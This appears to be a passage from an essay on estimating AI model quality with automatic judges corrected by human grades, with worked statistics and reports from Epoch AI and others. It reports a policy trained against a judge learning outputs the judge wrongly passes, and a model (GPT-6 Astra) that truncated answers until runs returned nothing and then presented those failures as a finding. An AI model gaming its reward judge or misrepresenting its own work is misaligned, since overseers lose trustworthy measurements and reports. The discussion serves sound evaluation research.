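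Correcting one model's grades with error rates measured on another can make a comparison less accurate. Suppose model A answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and model B answers 75 per cent. The judge grades 75 per cent of A's good answers and 75 per cent of its bad ones correctly, so J is 0.5. For B, both rates are 65 per cent. The judge passes 60 per cent of A's answers and 57.5 per cent of B's, so the raw grades put B 2.5 points behind. Correcting both with the error rates measured on A puts B 5 points behind, although its true score is 5 points higher.

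Fiedler found such a reversal in real data. Two judges graded answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In mathematics, each judge's J values for the two models were fairly close. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's, and the other had 0.09 and 0.38. The comparison with a shared correction came out confidently negative although the true difference was positive. In Fiedler's simulations, a power-tuned estimate with human labels for each model stayed reliable throughout. He advises reporting J for every model, with its uncertainty, before trusting a comparison, though this requires much of the labelling that a shared correction was meant to avoid.

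A correction can go stale simply because the models have improved. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project, such as a floor plan or an animated advertisement, at least as well as a paid professional. Human evaluators decide. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automatic judge for this test, an agent that opens both pieces of work and inspects them. Its makers adjusted one threshold so that the judge passed about as much of the work of four earlier models as people had, 3.3 per cent. Then they tried it on two newer models:

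| Model | Human evaluators | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge had presumably played no part in training either model. It had difficulty partly because checking this work takes the same computer skills as doing it. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. Catching that requires opening the 3D file. The judge ranked the models well, and its rank correlation with the human evaluators was 0.90, so it could track progress even though its pass rates were far too high.

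Even fresh human grades can mislead a developer who uses them to choose among snapshots of a policy. Suppose ten snapshots are equally fit and the developer estimates the fitness of each with a standard error of 2.1 points. The highest estimate will be about 3 points too high on average, so the developer needs a new sample of human grades for the chosen snapshot.

### A judge that was also the training reward

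Prediction-powered inference gives valid estimates with any judge, provided the human sample is fresh. However, the judge that supplied the training reward is an inefficient choice, because training increases the share of the policy's bad outputs that this judge accepts.

Suppose training continues until the judge passes 98 per cent of outputs while people still pass 65 per cent. The judge now wrongly passes 33.5 per cent of outputs and wrongly fails 0.5 per cent. Its grades hardly vary, so they carry almost no information about which outputs people would pass. With the best λ, 10,000 automatic grades are then worth about six human ones, compared with 188 in the original example. If the judge passes everything, the formula reduces exactly to the human pass rate on the small sample, so the developer gains nothing from paying for automatic grades.

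A judge from another developer is a better measure, because the policy wasn't selected to score well with it. How much better depends on how many mistakes it shares with the training judge. Evaluators can estimate this from the human sample too, by computing the correlation between the new judge's grades and the human ones before they collect thousands more from the judge.

### Letting people grade the most informative outputs

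So far the human sample has been random. Evaluators would often rather choose which cases people judge, and platforms that rank chatbots by human votes already do this, for instance by collecting more votes on close contests or new models. They have reason to use votes efficiently. In an October 2026 snapshot of the mathematics leaderboard at Arena, one such platform, the data were compatible with any rank from 1 to 29 for the top model.

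The simple average is biased when people grade a larger share of the judge's fails than of its passes, or the reverse. Suppose a developer distrusts the judge's fails and has people grade 240 of them but only 160 of its passes. In the original example people would overturn 24 of the fails and 34 of the passes. The simple average puts the overrating at (34 − 24) / 400 = 2.5 points, which gives a corrected pass rate of 77.5 per cent. But the judge passed 8,000 outputs and failed 2,000, so each graded pass represents 50 outputs and each graded fail about 8. With those weights, the overrating is 1,700 − 200 = 1,500 outputs in 10,000, and the estimate returns to 65 per cent.

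*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends this to rankings of many models, where the choice of the next comparison depends on earlier votes. The method divides each vote's contribution by the platform's probability of choosing that comparison, and adds judge predictions for prompts that nobody voted on. The paper proves that the confidence intervals are valid in large samples and that, with properly tuned weights, the judge never increases the variance in the limit. In the best case on simulated data, the method cut evaluation costs by 53 per cent at the same precision.

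An imperfect judge can't replace random human sampling altogether, and this limit seems more important to me than the savings.

A platform with a better judge needs fewer random comparisons, but it still needs some unless the judge is perfect. If the platform never makes a particular comparison, no weighting can correct for its absence.

### Two models that tied on a benchmark index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, grades models by hand on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results. The two models roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models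 tested met that standard on any task.

A correction based only on the index would have given both models the same estimate. But the index summarises performance on other tasks, not a judge's grades of the same outputs, so the 17 points reflect differences in both the grading and the tasks.

The previous round, in October, shows what hand grading picks up. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye define the score as the share of a rubric's items that an output meets. The items are those on which Epoch would assess an employee, and a score of 100 per cent means that Epoch could hand the task over. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, ran a pilot experiment in which it limited the length of answers so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A grader who reads only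 the write-up could easily credit that as a result. Hong and colleagues also warn that a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean a task is two-thirds automated, since the items met may be the easy ones and every output would have needed revision or been rejected.

In October GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had both scored 65 per cent on the hand grades, although GPT-6 Astra was ahead on the index. The relation between the index and the hand grades therefore changed within about a month, but both times Fable did better against GPT-6 Astra on the hand grades than on the index. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 6. A gap of 17 points would then probably reflect a real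 difference, but a gap of 5 could easily be chance. Epoch also chose the tasks from its own work and dropped one that models had largely mastered, so the averages describe performance on those tasks and not on office work in general.

Epoch's November study found that models preferred their own output to better human work. When a model grades its own outputs, or those of a closely related model, the correction from human scores is therefore likely to be large.

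### Errors that the correction can't remove

The correction compares the judge with the people who graded the small sample, so if they were hurried, liked being flattered or saw only part of what the policy did, their errors stay in the estimate. Suppose the 400 grades in the worked example came from people who had two minutes per answer, and experts who checked the sources would pass only 55 per cent of outputs. More quick grades would narrow the margin of error around the wrong number, 65 per cent. A hundred expert grades would double the standard error to about 5 points, but the estimate would centre on 55. If one expert grade costs as much as four quick ones, the expert grades are the better use of the money here. A developer who doesn't know how far off the quick graders are can have experts regrade some of the same outputs, then use the differences to correct the quick grades in the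 same way.

An average score can also hide rare but serious failures. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 outputs has a 67 per cent chance of not appearing in a random sample of 400, and one that occurs once in 10,000 has a 96 per cent chance. If people find no harmful output among the 400, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.75 per cent, or 7,500 per million outputs. They would have to grade about 30,000 outputs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a one-in-10,000 behaviour. Even if a case or two appeared, the pass rate would barely change, because it counts a dangerous answer the same as a dull one.

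Sending suspicious outputs to people helps measure the harm that the judge can recognise. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 10,000 outputs as possibly harmful, and people grade all 100 along with 300 random ones from the rest. They find 8 harmful outputs among the flagged ones and none among the others. Flagged harmful outputs therefore make up exactly 8 in 10,000. For the unflagged outputs, 300 clean grades rule out only rates above about 1 per cent, so the judge could have missed nearly a hundred more harmful outputs. A policy trained against a similar judge is most likely to produce the kind of harmful output that the judge misses.
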